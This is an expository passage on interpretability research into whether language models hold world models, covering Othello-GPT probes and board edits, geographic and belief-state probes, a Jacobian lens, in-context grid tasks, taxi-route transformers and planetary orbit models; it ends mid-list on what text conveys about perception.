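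When a chat model no longer states a fact, it may have lost the fact, or later training may have added something that overrides it, as the edit to "Paris" did in the example above. The model's answers alone can't show which happened. To find out, researchers can patch activations between the chat model and the foundation model, in either direction, at the end of the subject's name. If patching the chat model's subject vector into the foundation model still leads to the right answer, the fact is still in the chat model's weights.

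## How the current state of the world is held in the activations

When a language model follows a game played after its training, any representation of the position must be in its activations. Games are convenient for studying such representations because a researcher can calculate the true position after every move and compare it with a probe's output.

### A board in a network that reads only moves

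The best-studied case is Othello-GPT, which Dubois uses as his main evidence. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must enclose one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, to continue lists of moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and the input never includes the board, the colours or the rules.

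After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. On games it could not have seen, this copy's error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

They then fitted probes to the residual-stream vector at the latest move. Each probe had to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but probes with one hidden layer of their own, which can compute nonlinear functions, recovered almost the whole board:

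| Squares the probe got wrong (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, trained network | 21.9 | 20.6 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Linear probe, random network | 26.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Nonlinear probe, trained network | 11.3 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Nonlinear probe, random network | 25.5 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 26.4 |

Most of the calculation of the board must happen inside the trained network. A flexible probe might calculate the board from traces of the moves in the activations, but a network with random weights also passes on some information about the moves, and the same kind of probe gained almost nothing there. In the trained network, probes read the board more accurately up to layer 7 and slightly less accurately in the last layer, perhaps because only the next move matters by then. Probes were less accurate on a network trained on a much smaller set of championship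 games, with an error rate of 9.4 per cent at best.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, fitted linear probes to the same network to classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's. These probes were 99 per cent accurate by layer 4 and reached 99.6 per cent in later layers, while linear probes for black and white never got above 75 per cent.

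The difference arises because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 if the current player is black and −1 if white. The disc is black when m × p = 1 and white when m × p = −1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of m and p, and no such sum has the same sign as m × p in all four cases. If the network stores m and p, a linear probe for colour can therefore identify the empty squares but should get only about half of the rest right. On average over a game, about half of the squares are empty, so the probe should score roughly 75 per cent, which matches its measured score.

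This coding suits a network that has to make predictions for both players, since the rules for a legal move are the same for both colours. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The network also computes which squares are empty very early. A probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 76.8 per cent accuracy before the first layer's attention and 98.9 per cent straight after it.

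It is less clear how the network computes who owns each disc. A person would replay the game move by move, turning over the discs, but a transformer that did this would need one layer for each move, up to 60. Nanda and colleagues found that the network linearly represents which discs the latest move flipped, and they regard this as a clue to the rest of the mechanism.

### Editing the board

Both teams tested whether the network used its representation of the board by changing that representation. In the original experiment, the researchers adjusted the activations at the latest move until the nonlinear probe gave a different colour for one square, then repeated this at each later layer. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at every layer.

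If a board has N legal moves after the edit, the network's N most probable moves should be exactly those. Each missing or wrong move counts as an error.

| Average errors per position | Flipping a disc | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Edit with the nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a linear direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

When Li and colleagues edited the board held in Othello-GPT's activations, the network's predictions followed the edited board almost perfectly. This was true even for positions that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have been looking up a game it had seen. By this test, the board in Othello-GPT is a causal world model. However, in the second half of a game, the right moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the network also uses simpler rules.

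Later work makes it unlikely that these results are specific to one network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found the "mine" and "yours" coding, even in a version of Othello-GPT with a single layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' representations to the board without labelled examples, and the different models learned similar features. In chess, Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues found in 2021 that a model trained on move lists appears to keep track of the pieces, but they judged this from its moves. Adam Karvonen examined the activations of such models in 2024, and Dubois cites his work as a replication of the Othello result. Karvonen also probed for the players' skill,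 which, like the board, isn't written in the list of moves but helps to predict the next one.

### From boards to sentences

Othello-GPT deals only with a game that has exact rules, while a general language model reads about millions of different situations, most of them described incompletely. In their paper defining world models, Li and colleagues cite *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) as an early case. The model read English descriptions of a series of actions in a small, restricted setting, and probes recovered the resulting situation from its activations much better than chance, but far from perfectly.

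*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* used sentences such as "The cup is above the table", with 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes at the last token before the full stop identified the relation almost perfectly at layers 8, 16 and 24. If the model has something like a three-dimensional space, opposite relations should point in opposite directions, and "above and to the left" should be roughly the sum of "above" and "left".

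The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. In the full activation space at layer 24, "left" and "right" are only 15 degrees from being exact opposites, but "above" and "below" are 63 degrees off, and "in front" and "behind" are 84 degrees off, which makes them nearly unrelated. Adding two directions to get a diagonal one misses by about 67 degrees on average. Projecting the activations onto three main dimensions brings the opposites within 12 degrees and the sums within about 6. But the projection discards the dimensions in which the directions don't fit this pattern, so some of the improvement comes from the method.

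The researchers also added these directions to the residual stream at the final position and asked the model where the object was. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* reports these success rates:

| Direction added | Answers that matched it |
|---|---|
| Above, below, left | 100% each |
| Right | 79% |
| In front | 62% |
| Behind | 5% |
| All six | 74.3% |

The activations clearly affect the answer, but perhaps only by making the word "above" more likely. A stricter test would add the "above" direction for the cup and then ask about the consequences, such as whether the table is below the cup or what would happen if the cup fell. If the edit changes a spatial model, those answers should change too.

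The best-known probes on a large model concern lasting facts about the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama-2 the names of places, historical figures, works of art and other things with a location or date. Linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name could predict the latitude and longitude, or the date. The probes improved over roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The last token of a name is also where the feed-forward layers add facts about a subject, as described in the previous section. The weights thus hold the map and produce the activations, where a small part of it appears whenever the text mentions a place.

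### What word statistics already contain

Geographical probes face an objection that hardly applies to Othello. Texts tend to mention neighbouring places together, so a simple count of which words occur near each other already contains a rough map. Suppose that three towns A, B and C lie along a road in that order, and that they appear together in a collection of texts as follows:

| | with A | with B | with C |
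|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If we treat each row as the vector for a town, subtracting its first number from its third gives −18 for A, 0 for B and 18 for C, which puts the towns in the right order with equal gaps. This subtraction is a linear probe, and it recovers a map from counts alone. Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh showed in 2012 that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of the fictional Middle-earth in this way. A successful probe on Llama-2 might therefore reveal only a property of the text that the network has preserved.

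The objection shouldn't rest on raw counts alone. A table with a column for every word in the language is so wide that some linear function of it will fit nearly any map, including a false one. Li and colleagues therefore stress that the map can still be recovered when the counts are compressed into a few main dimensions.

A random network was a good control for Othello-GPT, but here it can't show whether a probe is picking up a model of the world or only word statistics, because it has never seen any text and has neither. A better control gives the same probe fixed word vectors, which contain the statistics and little else. Barenholtz made this comparison, described earlier, and found that the fixed vectors account for much of Llama-2's map but not all of it. A stricter test is to hold out whole regions when fitting the probe. When Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries or states, their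 probes did worse, but still clearly better than chance. The probes got the relative position of the missing places roughly right, but not their absolute position. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, the probes on Llama-2 failed.

Another control is to probe for a property that the words alone don't determine. "The cup is above the table" and "The table is above the cup" contain the same words, so averaging their fixed vectors gives the same result for both. A probe that identifies which object is on top must be using something the network computed from the word order. Othello board states also meet this condition, because the same square can hold a black or a white disc depending on the moves made after someone played there. Interventions show that the network uses a representation, but that representation could still have come from word counts, so they don't answer the objection.

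So far, the evidence for a learned model of the current situation is strongest in small networks trained on games, where the experiments are also best controlled. In large models, probes can recover a good deal of information about the world from the activations, but they reveal less about how much of it the network itself computed.

### Circles and beliefs

A single direction is a natural way to represent a quantity with two ends, such as latitude. It suits the days of the week less well, because Sunday would be at the opposite end from Monday. A circle solves this. If the days have numbers k from 0 to 6, each can have the position

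(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

and moving on by two days is then the same rotation wherever one starts. Joshua Engels and colleagues found circles of this kind for days and months in several language models in 2024. They also intervened on them and changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Each of the two coordinates is still a linear function of the activations, so a circle fits Li and colleagues' definition of a world model, with a model M that has two dimensions.

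Like the map, the circle could arise from word statistics alone. If the number of times two days appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the week, then each row of the table of counts repeats the row above it, shifted by one place. The main components of such a table are waves running around the week, and the two slowest are the cosine and sine above. The interventions are better evidence that the model uses the circle to calculate.

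Sometimes the text doesn't settle what state the world is in, and the best a model can do is to keep track of probabilities. Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s and has two hidden settings. In setting A, it prints 0 with a probability of 80 per cent, and in setting B with 20 per cent. After each symbol, it changes its setting with a probability of 10 per cent. Let b be the probability that it is in setting A. Seeing a 0 changes b to

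b′ = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b))

and the possible change of setting turns this into 0.9b′ + 0.1(1 − b′). If b starts at 0.5, one 0 raises it to 0.74 and another to 0.84. If the other symbol is a 1 instead, b falls to 0.43. This probability is the observer's belief state, and nobody can predict the machine better than by updating it correctly.

A belief state over two settings is a point on a line, and one over three settings is a point in a triangle, because its three probabilities add up to one. The points that an observer can reach after different sequences may form a fractal. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from such processes and found that a linear map from the residual stream reproduced the fractal. The formula for b′ involves a division, so the belief state isn't a linear function of the symbols, and so the network must have computed it.

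Some belief states give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. A network that only had to predict one step ahead could treat them as the same, but Shai and colleagues found that the transformers kept them apart. In some cases the information was spread over several layers instead of being in the last one. This is a stronger result than finding sentiment or an Othello board, because the transformers represent uncertainty about the world as well as its state, whereas the moves in Othello leave no uncertainty about the board. Dubois cites a later theoretical argument by Zhong and colleagues (2026) that training a model to predict several tokens at once pushes it towards belief states.

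These networks are tiny and the processes are artificial. Researchers don't yet know how far a large language model keeps such probabilities when it reads ordinary text.

### The Jacobian lens

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) presents a method called the Jacobian lens, which starts from the model's vocabulary instead. For any activation, the lens lists the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, at that position or later in the text.

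The researchers start with the residual-stream vector h at layer ℓ and position t, and calculate how a small change in it would alter the vector in the final layer at position t and at every later position. The table of these effects is a matrix called the Jacobian. They average it over positions and over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

Multiplying h by J_ℓ gives an estimate of its usual effect on the final layer. The unembedding matrix W_U then turns this into a score for each token:

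lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the "J-lens vector" of one token at layer ℓ. Averaging J_ℓ over texts matters because a concept may lead to an unusual output in a particular text, while the average captures the model's general tendency to put that concept into words.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly, as Geva and colleagues did with the vector for "Iron Man". Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers and the score for "spider" depended on the second. If later layers usually converted the first number into the second, an activation of (1, 0) in a middle layer would tend to lead to "spider". The logit lens would not detect this because the second number is still 0, but J_ℓ would because it includes the conversion.

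Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "spider" among its top lens words in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the part of the activations along the "spider" vector with the same amount of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions like this one produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers to separate questions about the capital, the language and the continent. This is closer to moving a place on a map than the one-way edits to weights described earlier are. It worked much less reliably across other topics, succeeding in 76 of 192 attempts.

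### Where J-space is and what it leaves out

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors could add up to almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define "J-space" as the set of weighted sums of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space contents at a given position are the sum of this kind that comes closest to the activation.

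On a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last, J-space carries lasting, abstract content from about 38 to 92. Before that range the lens gives mostly noise, and after it the lens gives the words the model is about to produce. An experiment that didn't depend on the lens found a change at the same depth. The researchers replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38 they settled close to one country or the other. A belief state would have kept the proportions, but a blended embedding is such an unnatural input that the result is weak evidence about how the model handles ordinary uncertainty.

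Other groups have tested how much these boundaries depend on the method. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found a similar split between early and late layers in the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, even with a lens fitted on only one text. But *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which studies models that pass the text through the same layers several times, found that the result can change with how the lens is fitted. In one example, 32 layers had no content when the lens was fitted one way, and no layers were empty when it was fitted another way. So an early layer that looks empty may just be one that the lens can't read.

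Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how 23 open language models from five families arrange their J-lens vectors. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same arrangement, the similarity between models rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 near the end. The unembedding vectors alone, which don't depend on context, scored 0.64. So, as with the geography in Llama-2, fixed vectors account for much of the structure and the layers add a smaller part.

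J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations, but it has an outsized effect on what the model can report. The researchers split the model's full representation of a concept into a part inside J-space, with 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a part outside it. They then asked the model to think of, say, a sport, and swapped its choice for another. The replacement appeared in the model's top five answers 59 per cent of the time when they swapped the inside part, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the outside part at the same strength.

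The model also uses the other 90 per cent or more. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of about 40 characters, it broke its own lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties had no effect. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model represented the line's length in both cases, but the length was in J-space only when the model had to state it or reason with it. Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position left the model about as good at multiple-choice questions and at finding answers in a supplied text. However, the strongest version of this ablation brought its accuracy on two-step questions close to zero.

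The lens also covers only concepts that have a token of their own, such as "spider". It can't show a latitude of 12.05 degrees south, a point on a circle or a belief of 0.74. Swapping number words worked poorly, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside J-space or represents them in a form that the lens vectors don't match. To find a map or a board in the activations, researchers still need a probe and a guess about what to look for.

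## Whether the model uses what it represents

When researchers edit the board represented in Othello-GPT's activations, its moves change, so the model uses that representation. But Othello-GPT has only one task, and that task requires the board. A general language model often reads about a situation before it learns what it will need the information for. To test whether a model can use what it represents in such cases, researchers describe small invented worlds in the prompt, so that neither the weights nor ordinary word statistics already contain the answer.

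### Worlds defined in the prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed sixteen unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They then took a random walk on the grid, moving from each word to a neighbouring one and writing it down. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, only the resulting list. Once the list was long enough, the model's average activations for the sixteen words formed a grid when projected onto their two main dimensions.

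To measure this, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. Dividing by the same sum over all pairs removes the effect of scale. For example, suppose B is a neighbour of both A and C, but A and C aren't neighbours. If the activations of A, B and C lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distances between neighbours add up to 2 and those between all pairs to 6, so the ratio is 0.33. If B and C swap places, the ratio is 0.83. Llama's energy fell as the walk got longer, and it reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions of the next word began to improve quickly.

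Park and colleagues also tested whether the map affects the predictions. They moved the activations at the last word to the coordinates of a different word, and checked whether the model's top prediction was now a neighbour of that other word:

| Edit | Ring of words | Square grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random direction | 17% | 16% |
| Two main dimensions | 61% | 57% |
| Three main dimensions | 77% | 68% |

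The map clearly has some effect, though they call this experiment rudimentary and don't claim that it fully explains the predictions.

A simpler mechanism, the induction circuit, might explain these results. Its attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. On a random walk, the copied word is always a legal next step, because consecutive words are always neighbours. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) reports that ablating the heads in these circuits made performance on the task substantially worse. The circuit could also produce the map as a by-product, because one of its heads writes the preceding word, which is always a neighbour, into each word's vector. Over many visits, the average vector for "apple" comes to contain a little of each neighbour, and each neighbour's average vector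 comes to contain a little of "apple", which brings these vectors closer together.

A task that copying can't solve is therefore a better test. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Each model received a random walk, then examples of a rule such as "go two steps down", given only as pairs of words. It then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4 × 4 grid, the models were right about 40 per cent of the time, whether the rule involved one step or two.

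Even this overstates how much the models used the map. For the one-step rule, a model that picked any word that had appeared next to the given one would be right 33 per cent of the time. For the two-step rule, the grid contains only eight possible pairs, which use each of the sixteen words once, and the prompt showed six of them. That left four words, including the given one, so a model that picked any of the other three would also be right 33 per cent of the time.

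The models could mostly follow the rules. When Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored above 75 per cent on the same grid. The map was also present in the activations during the walk, but it was less clear when the same words reappeared in the examples. The models did poorly even at predicting the next step when a few formatting tokens separated the walk from their reply, although the map was at least as clear in that case. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" for a task if researchers can read it from the activations but it plays no causal part in the response.

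Four larger commercial models from 2025 that reason in writing before they answer, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better. Some of them could handle words arranged in a line. All four failed on grids, although both Gemini models tested were almost perfect when the prompt stated the layout.

### What demonstrations change

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found a way to improve performance on this task without changing the weights. Before the final question, they showed the model up to 32 worked examples of the whole task, each with its own random walk, rule examples and answer. The layout was the same each time, but the words were in different places, so the model couldn't copy an answer. Accuracy rose on all five layouts and in all nine models, from seven model families, and then levelled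 off. (Lepori and colleagues had tried up to three demonstrations with the words in the same places and saw little benefit.)

The demonstrations did not make the map clearer. Probes recovered the layout about as well without demonstrations as with 32, and the Dirichlet energy hardly changed. But with demonstrations, the model encoded the map in different directions in activation space, so a probe fitted with them failed on activations produced without them. The words in the rule examples also reflected the layout more closely, and in the middle and later layers the final position attended relatively more to the walk.

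To see whether the model now used the map more, Matsutani and colleagues removed the directions that held it, refitted the probe to find whatever was left, and repeated the process. This did more damage than removing the same number of unrelated directions, and the difference was greater when the prompt contained demonstrations. They say this accounts for only part of the improvement, since the model can also learn shortcuts from demonstrations, such as ruling out words that the examples have already used.

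These results fit together because a representation can affect one output and not another. To predict the next step of a walk, the model starts from a word whose vector already contains information about its neighbours. To apply a two-step rule, it has to retrieve the positions of words from earlier in the text and use them in a way the walk never required. Demonstrations make it more likely to retrieve them. Li and colleagues define a causal world model relative to one aspect of the output at a time, so the same map can be causal for the next step and have almost no effect on the two-step rule. Finding a world model in the activations therefore doesn't tell us which questions the model can answer with it.

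### Testing whether a map is coherent

Researchers can also test what a network has learned by checking whether its outputs are consistent with any single world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents tests for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a street map or a board game.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" argues that checking whether a model's next move is legal is too easy a test to pass. In one of its examples, players drop discs into seven columns until the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, although it represents nothing about the board.

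Their alternative relies on longer continuations. Suppose a taxi can drive north from either of two street corners, but the sequence north, north, east is possible only from one of them. The next turn doesn't tell the corners apart, but the full sequence does. A theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode guarantees that in a minimal description of such a world, where no two states are duplicates, some sequence distinguishes any two states. Vafa and colleagues turn this into two tests:

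- For *compression*, they take two routes that end at the same corner. Any continuation that the model accepts after one route, it should also accept after the other.
- For *distinction*, they take routes that end at different corners. They list the shortest continuations that are legal from one corner but not the other, and check whether the model treats the same continuations as different.

A model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every step more than a small minimum probability.

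Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a ride's starting point, destination and turns. The models' next turns were legal nearly 100 per cent of the time, and probes suggested that the activations encoded the taxi's location, but the models did badly on the tests. The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by each model's routes, and found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they forced the taxi to take detours, the models' ability to find a route broke down. They concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the street map.

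### A faithful map behind faulty routes

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of one of these models, which had learned from random walks through Manhattan, and reached a different conclusion. In layer 18, they could identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy on new data. To test for streets, they added the direction for one intersection to the activations, gave the model a turn, and looked for the intersection whose direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent.

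The model also uses this map. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination, the model chose the turn that would reach the destination from there. This worked at least once, a lenient standard, for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test. The model has a separate representation of the direction to the destination, which the researchers call a goal compass. Ablating the compass left the turns legal but made it much harder for the taxi to reach distant destinations.

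The routes imply such a strange map because the model's representations of intersections overlap. It represents 4,516 intersections as directions in a space where 244 dimensions account for 90 per cent of the variation. That many directions can't all be at right angles, so a strong signal for one intersection also partly activates others. Researchers call this superposition. It does little harm when the signal for the true position is strong. But the tests used trips with a median length of 32 moves, whereas training rides began 9 moves from their destination. Late in a long trip, with the destination still far away, the signal for the true position weakens and the signal for a wrong intersection can exceed it.

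On these long trips, the taxi reached its destination 81 per cent of the time and made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent of rides. Beckmann and colleagues could still read its true position from the activations with 99 per cent accuracy. In one common type of failure, a wrong intersection briefly became the most active. Removing the interference from the position signal in these cases cut the probability the model gave to illegal moves by about 80 per cent. This shouldn't help so much if the stored map itself were wrong.

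Their analysis also shows that the compression score depended on how well the model handled the rest of the trip, as well as on whether it recognised the intersection it had reached. They inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, and the activations showed the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including 94 pairs that failed the compression test. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, though the model still had the right position at the end of both routes 99.8 per cent of the time.

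The reply shows that we can't infer from incoherent routes that the model's internal map is incoherent. But when the researchers repeated the test with forced detours, the model still made an illegal move on 25.6 per cent of rides, so anyone planning to rely on it should trust the behavioural test. Beckmann and colleagues analysed the map and its failures in detail only for the model trained on random walks. For other architectures, training data and objectives, they compared summary indicators of the same abilities.

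### Orbits without forces

A network may also have a coherent model that isn't the one researchers were looking for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, given as sequences of positions, and it learned to predict them very accurately. According to Newton's law of gravitation, the sun pulls on a planet with a force

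F = GMm / r²

where M and m are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this law, they:

1. fine-tuned the network on a small number of examples to give the force on a planet instead of its next position;
2. used it to predict forces that were not among the examples;
3. ran symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits the predictions.

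This test is based on the idea that a network which already organises orbits by mass and distance should need few examples to get the force right. But the search returned complicated formulas that looked nothing like Newton's and that changed with the sample of solar systems. The same search did find Newton's law when run on the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true state.

But a network can predict orbits without representing force. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. A few positions determine the ellipse and the planet's speed along it, which together determine the rest of the orbit. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues trained a transformer to predict coordinates as continuous numbers, with noise added to the training positions, and it learned to predict orbits by fitting ellipses. When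 they also restricted its attention to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian force.

The restriction makes sense mathematically. If x is the planet's position relative to the sun and Δt is the time between observations, then

xₜ₊₁ ≈ 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + aₜ Δt², where aₜ = −GM xₜ / r³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A network given a long stretch of the orbit can fit a curve to it. A network given only the last few positions is more likely to compute the acceleration aₜ, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

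The orbit study is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without having learned the underlying law. It is weaker evidence that the network had no world model, because an ellipse is also a simplified description of the solar system. The test is indirect, because fine-tuning shows what a network learns easily from a few examples, which may differ from what its activations already contain.

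The same paper reports evidence that networks trained on sequences tend to group states with the same legal next moves, even if the states differ in other ways. Beckmann and colleagues found this in the taxi model too. For 91 per cent of intersections, the direction was closer to the average for intersections with the same legal turns than to the average for any other group. This grouping loses distinctions that a different task might need. But if the model confuses two intersections with the same legal turns, its next turn is still legal, and it can then use the record of recent positions to correct the mistake.

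### Local rules and fractured representations

Othello-GPT's representation of the board may also be less unified than probes suggest. In *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues found that the network computes the board using many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. For example, one rule treats B4 as empty if it hasn't been played by the time someone plays A4. The network seems to have learned many such special cases rather than the single general procedure for turning over discs that a programmer would write.

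The finding concerns how the network produces the board, not whether it uses the board. The local rules belong to f₁, the map from the input to the internal space in Li and colleagues' notation, and Li and colleagues' definition requires only that the result match the world. Many rules working in parallel are also to be expected in a network with too few layers to replay a game move by move. The rules must be nearly complete for ordinary games, because the network's top prediction was so rarely illegal.

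However, the network probably also uses some rules that bypass its representation of the board. Li and colleagues accept, citing two studies of Othello-GPT, that it predicts moves using "a variety of brittle heuristics" even though it also has a world model. The early appearance of correct moves late in a game, described above, also suggests this.

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley extended this kind of worry to neural networks in general in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They studied tiny networks that each draw a single picture by taking a point's coordinates and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and the site produced variations on them. The researchers then used ordinary gradient-based training to make other networks draw the same pictures.

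The two kinds of network gave nearly identical outputs but worked very differently inside. In a Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing one weight could open the mouth or close an eye and leave the rest of the skull intact. Similar changes to the conventionally trained network distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues call its representation "fractured", because it computes the same thing separately in different places, such as the two sides of a symmetrical face. They also call it "entangled", because things that should vary independently affect one another. They hypothesise that large models have this problem too, and that it limits how well the models generalise and learn new things.

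This remains a hypothesis for language models. A network can learn to draw one skull without learning that a skull's mouth can open, whereas a language model is trained on text about millions of objects in many different states. The Picbreeder networks also produced a long series of other images before the skull, which may have favoured parts that could be changed separately. But the experiment shows that networks with very different internal structures can produce the same perfect output, so good performance alone can't rule out fracture in a larger network.

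### Telling a partial model from a set of heuristics

Li and colleagues would count an approximate match to their definition as evidence that a world model explains part of the network's behaviour, while heuristics may explain the rest. This position is reasonable, and the taxi model is a good example of it. But if researchers attribute every success to the world model and every failure to heuristics, no result could count against the claim.

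The two accounts do make different predictions about edits. If a network computes all its answers from a single representation of the taxi's position, editing that representation should change its answers about the legal turns, the direction of the destination and the streets that follow, and the new answers should agree with one another. If the network instead has separate rules for getting each answer from the list of past turns, an edit may change one answer and not the others. Fracture would produce the same pattern, since an edit to one copy of a fact wouldn't change the other copies.

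By this standard, the evidence is mixed. Swapping one country for another inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed several answers together, as expected if they relied on a shared representation, but such swaps failed more than half the time on other topics. After the edits to Othello-GPT, the moves it predicted as legal matched the edited board almost perfectly, but researchers scored only the next move. They could also have continued the game and checked whether later moves turned over the discs that the edited board implied.

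Mistakes can also help to separate the accounts. If a network has a good map but is wrong about its position, its errors should make sense from some other place on the map. About a quarter of the taxi model's illegal moves fit this description, because they came after the encoded position switched to an intersection whose direction partly resembled the true one. In another 29 per cent, the position signal had broken down so badly that the strongest competing intersection had almost nothing in common with the true one. Rebuilding the signal still removed most of the probability of an illegal move in those cases. This repair would not have changed the output of a set of rules that ignored the encoded position.

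A stricter experiment would move the taxi's encoded position to a distant corner with the same legal turns, then let the taxi drive for another twenty moves. Because the legal turns match, the first move couldn't show whether the edit had worked. If the model has a usable map, its later turns should be legal for the streets around the new corner. But Beckmann and colleagues found that the model works out the taxi's location from several recent positions, so the researchers would have to change all of them. Otherwise the taxi might return to its old streets because the model had used the unedited positions to correct the edit.

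## What text alone conveys about the perceived world

The taxi model's training data recorded every turn of every ride, whereas ordinary writing records the world much less completely. People who write about a sunset or a walk have seen the colours and felt the ground, but a text-only language model gets only their words. Its knowledge of the perceived world depends on how much information about the scene those words preserve and how much of that information training stores in the model's weights.

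### From a sunset to the weights

Suppose someone watches the sun go down over a harbour and posts the sentence "The sky turned orange". There are four steps between that sky and a language model, and each loses something:

1. *Perception.* The eye reduces the spectrum of the light to the responses of three types of cone cell. Physically different mixtures of light can therefore look identical.
2. *Description.* English has eleven basic colour terms, so choosing one of them conveys at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits. A computer screen typically uses 24 bits for the colour of a single dot. Writers also leave out what readers take for granted, such as the sky being above the water.
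3. *Collection.* Developers of a text-only model keep the sentence and drop the photograph next to it. Most of what people say aloud or point at never reaches them.
4. *Compression.* Training keeps what helps to predict the next token, within the limited capacity of the weights.

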